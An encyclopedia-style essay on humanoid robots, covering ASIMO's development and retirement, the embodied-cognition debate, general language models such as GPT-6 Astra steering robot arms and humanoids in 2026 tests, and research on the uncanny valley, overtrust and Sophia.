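Honda gradually automated more of these decisions. Honda's *Introducing a New ASIMO Featuring Intelligence Technology* (2002) announced a version that could wave back at people, shake hands, go where someone pointed, and walk around obstacles. It could also greet about ten people by name, if staff had registered their faces beforehand. In 2007, several ASIMOs could divide tasks among themselves by comparing how far each was from a job and how much battery charge it had left.

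Honda said only the 2011 version of ASIMO could keep moving without an operator's control. It estimated where a person would walk in the next few seconds and changed its path if they were likely to collide. It could also hold a bottle, twist off the cap and pour a drink into a soft paper cup without crushing it. These abilities were real, but Honda demonstrated them in situations its engineers had prepared.

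In July 2013, Honda put ASIMO to work as a guide at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, for a planned one-month trial. Honda planned for the robot to explain its own features and ask visitors questions they could answer by raising their hands. Naharnet's *Honda's Robot Museum Guide not Yet a People Person* reports that, when journalists came to see it, ASIMO could not distinguish people raising a hand to ask a question from people holding up a phone to take a picture. It stopped mid-action and repeated a programmed line: "Who wants to ask Asimo a question?"

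Much of the apparent conversation at the museum also depended on equipment around the robot. Six sensors in the ceiling located the crowd, and visitors chose written questions from a touch panel because the museum's ASIMO had no voice recognition. Honda had promoted the 2011 version as able to understand three people speaking at once, but perhaps the museum was too noisy for that. The journalists' reports show that a successful demonstration can be far from a working product, but they cover only one session at the start of the month-long trial, so they don't show how well ASIMO did overall.

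ASIMO's operators usually stayed out of sight during shows, so a spectator who saw the robot wave couldn't tell whether its software had detected a person or someone had pressed a button. IEEE Spectrum (2013), an engineering magazine, urged Honda to bring the operators on stage, arguing that this would be a more honest way to present what the robot could do.

### Product, research or advertisement

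Honda never sold ASIMO. It started a rental business in 2001 and offered the 2002 version to companies and public institutions, mainly for work such as reception. Honda also planned to use the 2005 version, which could push a cart, in its own offices at Wako from spring 2006. For a company that rented ASIMO to greet visitors, the attention the robot attracted was probably worth more than the labour it saved.

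Hirai wrote in 1999 that it would take a long time before a humanoid did any job better than a person, and that a badly chosen first job would only cause disappointment. He also advised against starting with dirty or dangerous work. Four years later Yoshiaki Sakagami, a chief engineer on ASIMO, acknowledged in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Interview with Asimo robot's chief engineer at Honda R+D* (2003) that people accepted the robot as "cute" but "not as a practical one".

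ASIMO was a great success as a performer. Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* counts 15,466 demonstrations over 20 years, about two a day, before an estimated two million visitors. ASIMO played football with Barack Obama and danced for Angela Merkel. In 2016 it welcomed passengers at Tokyo's Narita airport for a week, and Honda's *ASIMO to Welcome Visitors Arriving at Narita International Airport* gives the purpose as showing off the company's technological strengths. But SHINE's *Robot lost for words when asked a question* reports complaints in 2013 that Honda's robots were little more than an expensive toy, soon after Japan had needed robots at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant.

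Still, advertising does not explain the machine's design very well. Although a mascot could have rolled on hidden wheels, Honda spent ten years on legs, balance and arms before it showed P2. Honda also got some use out of the research. It links ASIMO to two walking aids, one with motors that move the wearer's legs forward and back and another that supports part of the wearer's weight. The Engineer reported that Honda was applying the robot's posture control, image and voice recognition, and crash avoidance to its car research. Engadget's *Honda ends development of its bipedal Asimo robot* (2018) also mentions a self-balancing motorcycle.

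It is hard to say how much of this Honda would have developed without ASIMO. A self-balancing motorcycle needs balance control, but developing that doesn't require building a humanoid first. Most likely, Honda began ASIMO as research towards a household product, and the robot became an advertisement as that product failed to arrive.

Sony's experience was similar. It had already sold a robot dog, Aibo, to people who wanted company or amusement, so it knew that customers would pay for a robot that did no chores. In 2003 it presented QRIO, a humanoid small enough to stand on a table, but Brooks notes that it never sold any. Sony stopped work on both robots in 2006. Small humanoids later found buyers in research, where a robot that is no good at housework can still be used to study walking or teamwork. Nao, which the French company Aldebaran introduced in 2007, replaced Aibo as the standard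 robot in an international robot football league.

### Why Honda stopped

Honda last upgraded ASIMO in 2011. In June 2018 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that the company had ended development. But Honda's spokesman, Hajime Kaneko, said that research on humanoids would continue, though future robots might not be called ASIMO, according to *End of the line for ASIMO, Japan's famed robot?* (2018). The existing robots kept performing until 31 March 2022, when they gave their last shows at Miraikan and at Honda's headquarters in Tokyo. Honda continued to sell ASIMO souvenirs, according to VOI's *After Successfully Impressing The Public For 20 Years*, and in 2025 it gave the name to an operating system for electric cars.

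Competition was one likely reason. IEEE Spectrum argued in 2018 that newer humanoids, especially those from the American company Boston Dynamics, could do things ASIMO could never match. Honda could spend heavily on a new generation and perhaps still fall behind, or it could use what it had learned to build something useful. The magazine thought the second option was clearly better.

Honda itself gives a different reason. A robot that walks on two legs among people can fall on them. After years of work on this and other problems, the company concluded that a fully autonomous two-legged robot that was safe for bystanders in a fall still needed long-term research, new laws, and public agreement on how people should live with robots, and it wanted to offer something useful sooner.

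Honda therefore decided to build various robots, each with a more specific purpose, instead of one humanoid for every situation. One idea is a remote-controlled robot that would let a doctor at home treat someone at the scene of an emergency. Kato had argued that a universal robot should have a human shape. Honda's decision did not really refute him, because Honda lost the main reason for that shape when it gave up, at least for the time being, on making a universal robot.

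### Walking without general reasoning

ASIMO ran, climbed stairs and greeted people by name, but at the museum its software misjudged why visitors raised their hands. People can usually tell whether someone is asking a question or taking a photograph because they know what phones are for and what visitors do in museums, whereas ASIMO had rules for detecting a raised arm. A spectator could still easily take all its abilities for the work of a single mind. Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* encourages that impression a little by listing, among the robot's achievements, the ability to understand spoken words and to act on the estimated intentions of people nearby.

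Its walking software needed no such knowledge, because it used equations that Honda's engineers had written to connect forces, angles and the positions of footsteps. Those equations can keep a robot upright on a staircase, but they can't help it decide whether to climb. In 1999, when P3 could already walk well, Hirai listed the ability to make its own judgements, even about how to get around an obstacle, among the problems still to solve.

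Later versions of ASIMO handled some of these problems, but with a separate function for each. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, describes the control system as a set of independent computers for tasks such as movement, recognition and power management, which exchanged information through an internal message board. Adding face recognition to such a system helps the robot greet people but not pour drinks. Sakagami seems to have seen the limits of this approach, since he thought Honda would have to study how the human brain works to take the next step.

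A human-like body may still be useful for developing intelligence. Some researchers believe that minds develop through having a body and acting with it. ASIMO barely tests this theory, because its engineers programmed it to walk instead of letting it learn from its own falls.

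## Whether intelligence needs a human-like body

In his 1948 paper "Intelligent Machinery", the British mathematician Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing a man with machinery, part by part. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and powered arms, and an enormous computer would control it from a distance. Brooks explains in his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing suggested instead finding out what a brain "more or less without a body" could do in five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

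Most early AI research also did without a body, producing programs that played chess and proved theorems. Brooks thought this had misled the field. His *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) argues that computer design had strongly influenced how researchers thought about thinking, although intelligence in living things works completely differently. He also took up another idea from Turing's paper, "cultural search", that people learn largely from those around them.

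### The argument for a human body

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting with it. As a case for building humanoids, the argument goes like this:

1. People build their concepts out of bodily experience, so a machine without such experience cannot have the same concepts.
2. People learn much of what they know from other people, and they will teach a machine more naturally if it looks and reacts like a person.
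3. A machine with a human-like mind therefore needs a human-like body, both to have the experiences and to attract the teaching.

The first premise comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whose philosophical work guided the early plans for MIT's humanoids. Brooks gives some of their examples in *Humanoid Robots*, an article about those machines. People speak of a warm greeting because as children they felt their parents' body heat when shown affection. They call an important day "big" because parents are both important and big. They say the future lies ahead because people walk forwards. On this account, more abstract ideas build on such metaphors and so depend indirectly on the body.

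One can accept that a mind needs some body, meaning sensors and a way of acting whose effects it can observe, without accepting that the body must be human. Crows and octopuses solve problems with bodies very unlike ours, so the stronger claim is implausible for problem-solving in general. It is more plausible for specifically human concepts, but even there it isn't clear how much of the body matters. A machine on wheels, like Turing's artificial man, also moves forwards. People born without arms or legs grow up to think and talk like anyone else, although they have human brains and human company, which a robot lacks.

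The second premise is more about how people teach than about how minds work. If a machine can learn from books or recordings, it doesn't matter much whether people find the machine natural to teach.

### Cog, Kismet and iCub

Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began building Cog in 1993 to study how people represent the world. It had a torso, two arms, simple hands and a head with moving cameras, but no legs. Like human eyes, the cameras jumped to a new target, followed a moving one smoothly, and compensated when the head turned. Cog could also find faces and estimate where a person was looking.

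Cog ran on more than a dozen computers, none of which controlled the others. An attention system pointed its cameras at skin colours, bright colours or fast movement. The camera images then determined which behaviours became active, so the robot's actions fitted together without a central plan. Cog learned by trial and error to point its arm at whatever its cameras were aimed at. This was learning through a body, but it was still far from metaphors about affection or time. The team found that too many problems of perception and movement were unsolved, and that it needed to study social interaction first.

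Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet for that purpose in the late 1990s. It was only a head and neck, with 17 motors that moved its eyes, eyebrows, ears, lips and jaw. Its software sorted tones of voice into praise, prohibition, soothing and calls for attention, and changed the robot's expression to match. Kismet did not understand words, and it answered in random English sounds. Some people still had long conversations with it. One man asked it to look at his watch, and it did, because he had raised his wrist into view and tapped the watch face.

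At the start of each session, Kismet and the visitor often interrupted each other. After a few minutes they interrupted each other much less, but only because the visitor had adapted. People treated Kismet rather like a child, as the second premise predicts, but the robot could not learn much from being treated that way.

The iCub, which a European research project began developing in 2004, came closer to a robot that learns as children do. It is about a metre tall, with the proportions of a small child, and its design is public so that many laboratories can work on the same body. In one experiment, the robot learned archery using a program that adjusted its aim after each shot, and it hit the centre of the target after eight attempts. In another, it learned the names of objects by linking each name to its posture when it saw the object. Changing its posture at the wrong moment disrupted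 the learning, and psychologists then found a similar effect in infants.

The naming experiment is some of the best evidence for the first premise, because it links a word to a bodily state. However, the researchers had built the link between posture and words into the software, so the experiment shows that such a mechanism could explain how infants behave, but not that learning words requires it. Learning archery and object names also did not give iCub robots anything like a child's general understanding. Each experiment had its own learning program, and nobody has raised an iCub from one skill to the next over several years.

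None of this refutes embodied cognition. The robots had weak computers and narrow learning methods by today's standards, so their limits may have had little to do with their bodies. Brooks did not claim that the human form would be essential. He thought researchers might learn about social signals from humanoids and apply the lessons to other machines, such as a driverless truck negotiating with human drivers at a crossing.

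### Broad abilities without a body

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, worked on robots before it became known for language models. In 2019 it presented a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The program controlling the hand had practised in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years, and the best version succeeded in about 20% to 60% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021). The company ended this work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, said that learning methods made gigantic progress wherever data was plentiful, but that robotics had too little.

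Language models learn from plentiful text by predicting what comes next, and many now learn from images as well. Without a robot body, they have learned to translate, write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss law or medicine. Translation and mathematics were both on Turing's 1948 list. These models are the strongest evidence against the idea that a machine needs a body to develop broad abilities.

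A defender of embodied cognition can reply that people with bodies wrote the text these models learn from. A language model has never felt warmth, but it has processed many sentences in which people connect warmth with affection. This seems right, and it may explain part of why the models work so well. It also weakens the case for humanoids, because it means a machine can benefit from bodily experience it never had. Tests of ability can't settle whether a model's concept of warmth is really like a person's.

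Until recently the models were also very bad at physical tasks such as picking up a cup, even though they could describe how to do them. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the attempts to fix this. In 2022 Google's SayCan used a language model to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but separate software had to make the movements. A year later Google researchers created RT-2 by training a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and verbal instructions and outputs robot movements. Its largest version could give only one to three commands a second.

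These systems still needed robot-specific training. Anthropic tested general models without that training and reported in July 2026 that they were still poor at moving a robot arm directly.

### GPT-6 Astra and the robot arm

OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to work directly inside software, Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An Economist article republished by Hindustan Times notes that Astra is not designed for the physical world but can paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm.

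Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, made that painting demonstration. He gave Astra a robotic arm, brushes and a reference picture, and the results were good after five rounds. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra planned where to start, then checked its progress through a camera. The demonstration came from an OpenAI employee and shows one successful painting, so independent tests are more informative.

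In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up one such test in a simulation with two robot arms. At each turn, the model, Astra, received three camera images, the positions of the arms and the number of steps left. It replied with a target for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometric software then worked out the joint angles, moved the arms and returned new images along with any error in position. Nobody trained Astra on the tasks, and no separate neural network controlled the movements, so Astra had to choose every target itself.

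The table compares general models with specialised robot models on four simulated tests. Understanding Robots gives Anthropic's results on LIBERO, a single-arm test, and Zhang and colleagues ran RoboDojo. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) covers RoboMME, in which the robot must remember what it saw earlier. The figures for Nvidia's RoboLab-120 come from unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

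| Test | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Claude Mythos Preview: 5.5% | MolmoAct: 86% |
| RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra: 22.5% | DM0.5: 19.3% |
| RoboMME | GPT-6 Astra: 92.1% | PonderPounce-9B: 60.8% |
| RoboLab-120 | GPT-6 Astra: 74.8% | best on the leaderboard: 51.0% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows can't be compared. Within RoboDojo, the older GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same controls, so the improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra is very large. The specialised models in RoboDojo lacked the written task descriptions that Astra received, so Astra's narrow lead over them means less than its lead over GPT-5.5.

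Astra's results on RoboDojo varied widely between tasks. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, which the best specialised model never did. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, against 78.7% for the best specialised model, and once knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found similar variation with real robot arms. According to Huxiu, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

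In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra studied successful demonstrations beforehand and was given up to ten times the usual number of steps. In simulation, its success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9%, largely because it could notice a failed action and try again. Extra attempts helped much less on the study's eight real robot set-ups, which included arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid, because a real robot can damage itself or the object and some mistakes can't be undone. The study concludes that Astra has largely reached competence with robots but not "practical embodied intelligence".

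Speed and cost are part of the problem. In Nvidia's test, the most successful way of using Astra cost about $36 per completed task. A cheaper way cost about $2 but averaged 18.6 seconds per decision, while specialised models decide in milliseconds. Some of the slowness comes from the controls, not the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which real arms had to stand three bottles upright. After Robocurve let Astra send several commands at once and adjust its speed, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five out of ten to all ten.

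### The same models in a human body

General models can also direct a humanoid. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs per task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano and walk around packages without moving them. But none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and every time a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

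A separate controller kept the G1 balanced throughout. Language models are too slow for that job. In another demonstration in Huxiu's report, someone tried to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, and it lasted about five seconds. ASIMO's balance was also controlled separately from its decisions, though a person often made them.

If human-like thinking had to grow out of a human body, as the strong version of embodied cognition holds, we would not expect a model to learn mathematics and law from text first and then direct an arm, a wheeled robot and a humanoid within months. The models' use of cameras is another small example. Cog's builders copied the human eye, but in one RoboDojo task Astra did something no human eye can do, moving its other arm so that the camera on that wrist could see what the held object was hiding. The instructions had advised Astra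 to use the spare camera, so it did not invent the method, but it did apply it with a body unlike any person's.

However, Astra may have had some physical experience, through robot data in its general training. Nobody trained it for these particular tests, but OpenAI employed robotics researchers while developing it. If its training did include robot data, that might support the weak claim, that some experience of acting in the world helps. But most of the data would presumably have come from robot arms, which are far more common in research than humanoids.

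### Whether physical understanding is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start a company, has argued for years that language models don't understand the physical world and that training on text cannot give them that understanding. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because the teenager already knows how objects move. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly from video, forming a world model that predicts how a scene will change and how an action will affect it.

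Some of Astra's failures fit this criticism. Zhang and colleagues describe errors in how high it lifted an object, the angle at which it approached and when it corrected itself, even when it seemed to have understood the task. They call the missing ability physical common sense, an implicit grasp of contact, force and collisions. They say they can't separate a lack of physical knowledge from poor vision or clumsy controls. In a household test designed for *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model left a refrigerator open because it lost track of changes it had made earlier. It also struggled to figure out how unfamiliar mechanisms worked.

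Other results count against a strict version of LeCun's argument. Astra was trained largely as a language model, yet it handles many physical tasks it had probably never seen. It also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that let the model reuse more of its earlier reasoning. Astra wrote down the rules it found as a compact model of the environment. That is a kind of world model, although a game with clear logical rules is much easier to describe than a wet cup or a folded shirt.

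Even if LeCun is right, his argument doesn't require a human body. A child's eyes may take in a great deal of data, but a camera on a car or a shelf can record the same kind of scene. The Economist reports that the self-driving companies Wayve and Waymo already train their systems with world models, which helps the cars cope with outlandish situations. These models struggle with situations their training data doesn't cover, so they still need more data from the real world, which cars can also collect.

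Touch is a harder case because it requires contact, not just a view. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told The Economist that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a single grain of sand. Brooks also cites the lack of touch in his case against today's humanoids. If general intelligence requires touch, machines would need skin or fingertips with good sensors, but these could be on the end of a fixed arm.

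### Robots as the next step in AI

Companies that build humanoids often present them as the next stage of AI. The Economist describes general-purpose robots, usually humanoid, as the peak of a vision in which artificial general intelligence moves from screens into the physical world. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the humanoid Optimus, promises an age of "amazing abundance". This is mostly a claim about what intelligent robots could do for the economy, which is different from claiming that building robots will make AI more intelligent.

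OpenAI seems to have held something like the second view when it recruited people to work on humanoids in 2025. Trud's *Разработват човекоподобни роботи с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on an article in Wired, describes the new team as part of the company's strategy for general intelligence. It gives two reasons: controlling a body is a good test for AI because it requires movement, perception, planning and communication at once, and robots that interact with their surroundings produce data that text doesn't contain.

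The argument about data is stronger. William Shi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot told The Economist that all robotics companies have suffered from a lack of data. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people remotely operate robots in settings such as a mock convenience store. A robotics executive in California estimates that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video. If that data taught AI systems things they couldn't learn otherwise, robots would contribute to general intelligence. But a wheeled robot with arms could collect it too. Reflex, a two-metre robot The Economist visited in Brooklyn, has arms and pincers on a wheeled base. Google DeepMind has put one of its reasoning models into Spot, a four-legged robot, according to The Independent's *Robot dog can now read and reason after AI upgrade*.

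A human-like shape may also make recordings of people easier to use, because the robot's limbs correspond to theirs, but this advantage is uncertain for general models. Huxiu describes an experiment by Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who filmed a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video. Astra then got a robot arm to do the task on the first attempt. A single demonstration on social media is little evidence of reliability, but it suggests that a machine can learn from a human movement without having a human body.

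In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. At the beginning of the year, the researchers had expected robotics to build on video-generating models such as OpenAI's Sora. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), the company changed its mind because its general models, including Astra, could be used directly for robots. OpenAI was also cutting costs, so its explanation may be incomplete. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the decision to mean that OpenAI now considers robotics one more application of general intelligence, like tools for programming or legal work.

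That is nearly the reverse of the claim that robots lead to general intelligence. Not everyone in the field agrees with OpenAI. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, argues that robot makers have an advantage because their machines gain experience in real factories. Pete Florence, whose company Generalist trains models for robots, doubts that any current model will clearly dominate robotics in the long run. Both have a commercial interest in specialised robot models, as OpenAI has in general ones, and none of these arguments depends on the robot's shape. OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes to show it in public in 2027.

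## How people respond to human-like machines

Ichiro Kato wanted his robots to look human partly because he expected people to communicate with them more easily. In 1970, the year Waseda University started its first humanoid project, another Tokyo roboticist, Masahiro Mori, warned in a short magazine essay, *The Uncanny Valley*, that the likeness could go too far. He proposed that people like a robot more the more human it looks, until it looks almost human and they suddenly find it eerie, and that they would like it again only if the likeness became nearly perfect. On a graph of liking against human-likeness, the uncanny valley is the dip just before the human end.

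Mori's main example was a prosthetic hand. It can pass for a real one at a glance, but anyone who shakes it is startled by its limp, cold grip. He placed industrial robots low on the graph, toy robots higher up and corpses in the valley. He thought movement made the effect stronger. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile became creepy when slowed to half speed. Mori advised designers to aim for a moderate likeness. He pointed out that glasses can be attractive without looking like eyes.

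Mori's curve was a conjecture. He had not collected any ratings, and most research on his idea came more than thirty years later.

### Tests of the uncanny valley

The uncanny valley hypothesis is hard to test because researchers have to measure human-likeness separately from liking, and they need many robots near the human end of the scale. They can also create a valley by accident if they pick ugly androids. Some experimenters blended a photograph of a robot with one of a person in small steps. This controls human-likeness precisely, but the blends can have blurred or doubled features that people dislike regardless of how human the face looks.

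In *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*, Mathur and Reichling (2016) used photographs of 80 real robot faces, chosen by fixed rules. Online participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked and how likable it was. As the faces became more human, their likability rose, fell, and then rose again for the most human ones. This dip, known as the uncanny valley, also appeared with a separate set of edited faces, and it influenced how much money participants entrusted to each robot in an investment game.

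A larger team repeated the test in *Uncanny but Not Confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020), with 182 faces of robots and people and 358 participants. The team again found a valley, though closer to the mechanical end than Mori's theory suggests. They also tracked participants' mouse movements as they sorted the faces into robots and humans, since people who hesitate take a less direct path. The faces that were hardest to sort were not the ones people liked least. This counts against a popular explanation of the valley, that people feel uneasy because they can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a machine.

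Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman combined 247 results from 72 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (2022). On average, people rated eerie figures 1.01 standard deviations worse than comparison figures, which is a large difference. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 84% of the ratings for the comparison figures would be better than the average rating for the eerie ones. However, the largest effect (1.46) came from human faces that researchers had distorted, which robot makers are unlikely to copy.

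The evidence from robots alone is more limited. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) covered 49 studies (3,556 participants) that all used the same questionnaire to measure human-likeness and liking. People liked robots more as human-likeness rose from low to medium. Too few studies included very human-like robots to show whether liking falls at higher levels of human-likeness.

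Most of these experiments also measured first impressions. For *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley* (2015), Złotowski and colleagues had people meet either an android or a more machine-like humanoid several times. People found both robots less eerie with repeated meetings. The uncanny valley is therefore fairly well supported for pictures of faces, but much less certain for a machine that someone sees every day. It probably matters little for robots like ASIMO, whose dark visor kept it far from looking human.

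### Machines that seem to feel

One explanation for the eeriness is that a human-like face makes people think the robot can feel. Gray and Wegner (2012) tested this in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* by showing 120 people a short video of Kaspar, a child-sized robot with a simple rubber face. Half saw it from the front, and half saw it from behind, with its electrical parts in view. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and were more inclined to believe that Kaspar could feel pain and fear, but they were no more inclined to believe that it could plan or control itself.

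A front view differs from a back view in many ways, so Gray and Wegner ran a second experiment that involved no human-like body. About 45 people read about a supercomputer. Some read that it could have feelings, others that it could plan and act, and others that it was just a powerful computer. Participants found the computer with feelings the most unnerving. In a third experiment of about the same size, participants read about a man and found him most unnerving when he was described as unable to feel.

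Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard feeling as essential to humans and absent from machines, and are disturbed by a machine that seems to feel or a human who seems not to. The samples were small, but the supercomputer result is important because the machine made people uneasy without looking human. A human face is one way to suggest that a machine has feelings, and software that talks about its feelings may have the same effect.

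Social psychologists had found that groups can feel threatened when another group becomes too similar to them. In *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) suggested that humans as a group might react to robots in this way. In two studies, participants looked at pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoids and androids. They expected androids to do the most damage to humans and human identity, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. In the second study, participants also thought androids blurred the line between humans and robots the most, and this accounted for their greater concern about androids.

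Concern rose with each step towards the human form, so these results show no valley. Mara and colleagues found that liking also rises, at least up to a medium likeness. Both can be true, since someone can find a humanoid more appealing than a factory arm and still worry more about a society full of humanoids. But the participants judged pictures, and their answers are evidence about fear, not about how dangerous the robots would be.

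### Appearance and the job

Whether people want a robot to look human also depends on what it is for. In *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003) had students choose between pictures of robots for various jobs. The students tended to prefer human-like robots for sociable work, such as guiding museum visitors, and machine-like ones for work such as assisting in a laboratory.

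Their other experiments kept the robot's body the same and changed its manner. People exercised longer with a serious robot leading them than with a playful one, but they cooperated more with the playful robot on a light-hearted task involving jelly beans. So a robot's manner can also suit one task better than another.

The preferences seem to have lasted. In *Why Context Matters* (2022), Roesler and colleagues described different workplaces to people and had them choose a robot for each. Participants chose less human-like robots for industry and more human-like ones for social settings, and showed no clear preference for service work.

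People can prefer a robot without working well with it. *A Meta-analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 results from 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium positive effect on average, but its size depended on what the researchers measured and where the robot was meant to work.

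Human-like features do not always make people trust a robot more. In *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention* (Onnasch and Hildebrandt, 2021), people worked with an industrial robot either with or without such features. They did not trust the human-like version more, and they judged it to be less reliable. The features also drew their eyes away from the parts of the task they needed to watch, which could be a safety problem beside a moving arm.

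### Following a robot that is wrong

People may not use a robot they distrust, but trusting one too much can lead them into danger. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency in a building unfamiliar to the participants. A robot led each of the 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious mistakes on the way, such as going into the wrong room first. While each participant completed a questionnaire, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. Outside the meeting room, the robot pointed towards a back exit that participants had not used, although they could have left through the marked door they had come in through.

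All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

Human shape can explain very little of this. The robot was a wheeled base with a lit sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two simple arms for pointing. It had no face, and the experiment did not include a humanoid robot for comparison. People learned from the sign that the robot was built for this emergency, and they may also have assumed that a university would not put volunteers at real risk.

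*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth and colleagues, 2017) shows more clearly that a robot's apparent role matters. A wheeled robot waited outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the researchers disguised the same robot as a food delivery machine, 16 of 21 did. The disguise gave the robot an apparent reason to be there without making it look more human.

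To measure the effect of shape, researchers have to change a machine's appearance while keeping its behaviour the same. Onnasch and Hildebrandt did this with an industrial robot, and people's trust fell more steeply after a failure when the robot had human-like features. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) found that trust in on-screen advisers held up better after mistakes when the adviser was more human-like, which is nearly the opposite result. The setting may explain the difference, since an adviser on a screen has a more social role than a factory robot. People can overtrust machines that don't look human, and it isn't yet clear when a human shape makes overtrust worse.

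### Sophia

Another mistake is to take a human appearance as evidence of human abilities. Many people believed that Sophia, an android introduced in 2016 by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, could think. Hardly anyone would mistake Sophia for a woman, because although its face is flexible and expressive, the back of its skull is transparent and shows the electronics inside.

The robot Sophia gave interviews, appeared on television and spoke at conferences. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted Sophia citizenship, and a month later the United Nations Development Programme named the robot an "innovation champion". David Hanson, the founder of the company that built Sophia, told an American television host that the robot was basically alive.

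The software was much more ordinary. Depending on the occasion, Sophia recited prewritten lines, chose replies as a chatbot does, or ran experimental research programs. Ben Goertzel, then the company's chief scientist, acknowledged to The Verge in 2017 that a beautiful smiling face makes people feel that general intelligence may be near, while an explanation of his reasoning software means nothing to them. Yann LeCun judged the performance much more harshly, comparing it to stage magic.

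A government would probably not have granted citizenship to Sophia's software on a laptop. The robot's face contributed to the mistake, but so did the company's publicity and interviewers who went along with the act. A 2026 language model could make an android much better at conversation than Sophia was, which might create a new version of the problem. Someone who has had an intelligent conversation with a robot could easily assume that it also has the skill to lift a frail person out of a chair.

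### Trust, privacy and dignity

Lemaignan and colleagues argue that such misunderstandings are a general problem with humanoids. Lemaignan himself works for PAL Robotics, a Spanish company that makes humanoids, so this is partly criticism from inside the industry. The argument about trust has three steps:

1. People read intention and emotion from gaze, tone of voice and gesture.
2. A humanoid can produce these signals without any understanding behind them.
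3. People therefore begin to trust the robot before they have seen whether it is reliable.

According to the paper, the result may be "trust-inducing rather than trustworthy machines". Someone who overestimates a humanoid may stand too close, give it the wrong job or wait too long to step in when it malfunctions. The paper's remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the robot has shown it can do. For example, a robot might indicate when it is unsure or when a task is beyond its limits. The first two steps fit what happened with Kismet, the robot head at MIT that held long conversations in random sounds. The mixed results on trust make the third step less certain, particularly in factories.

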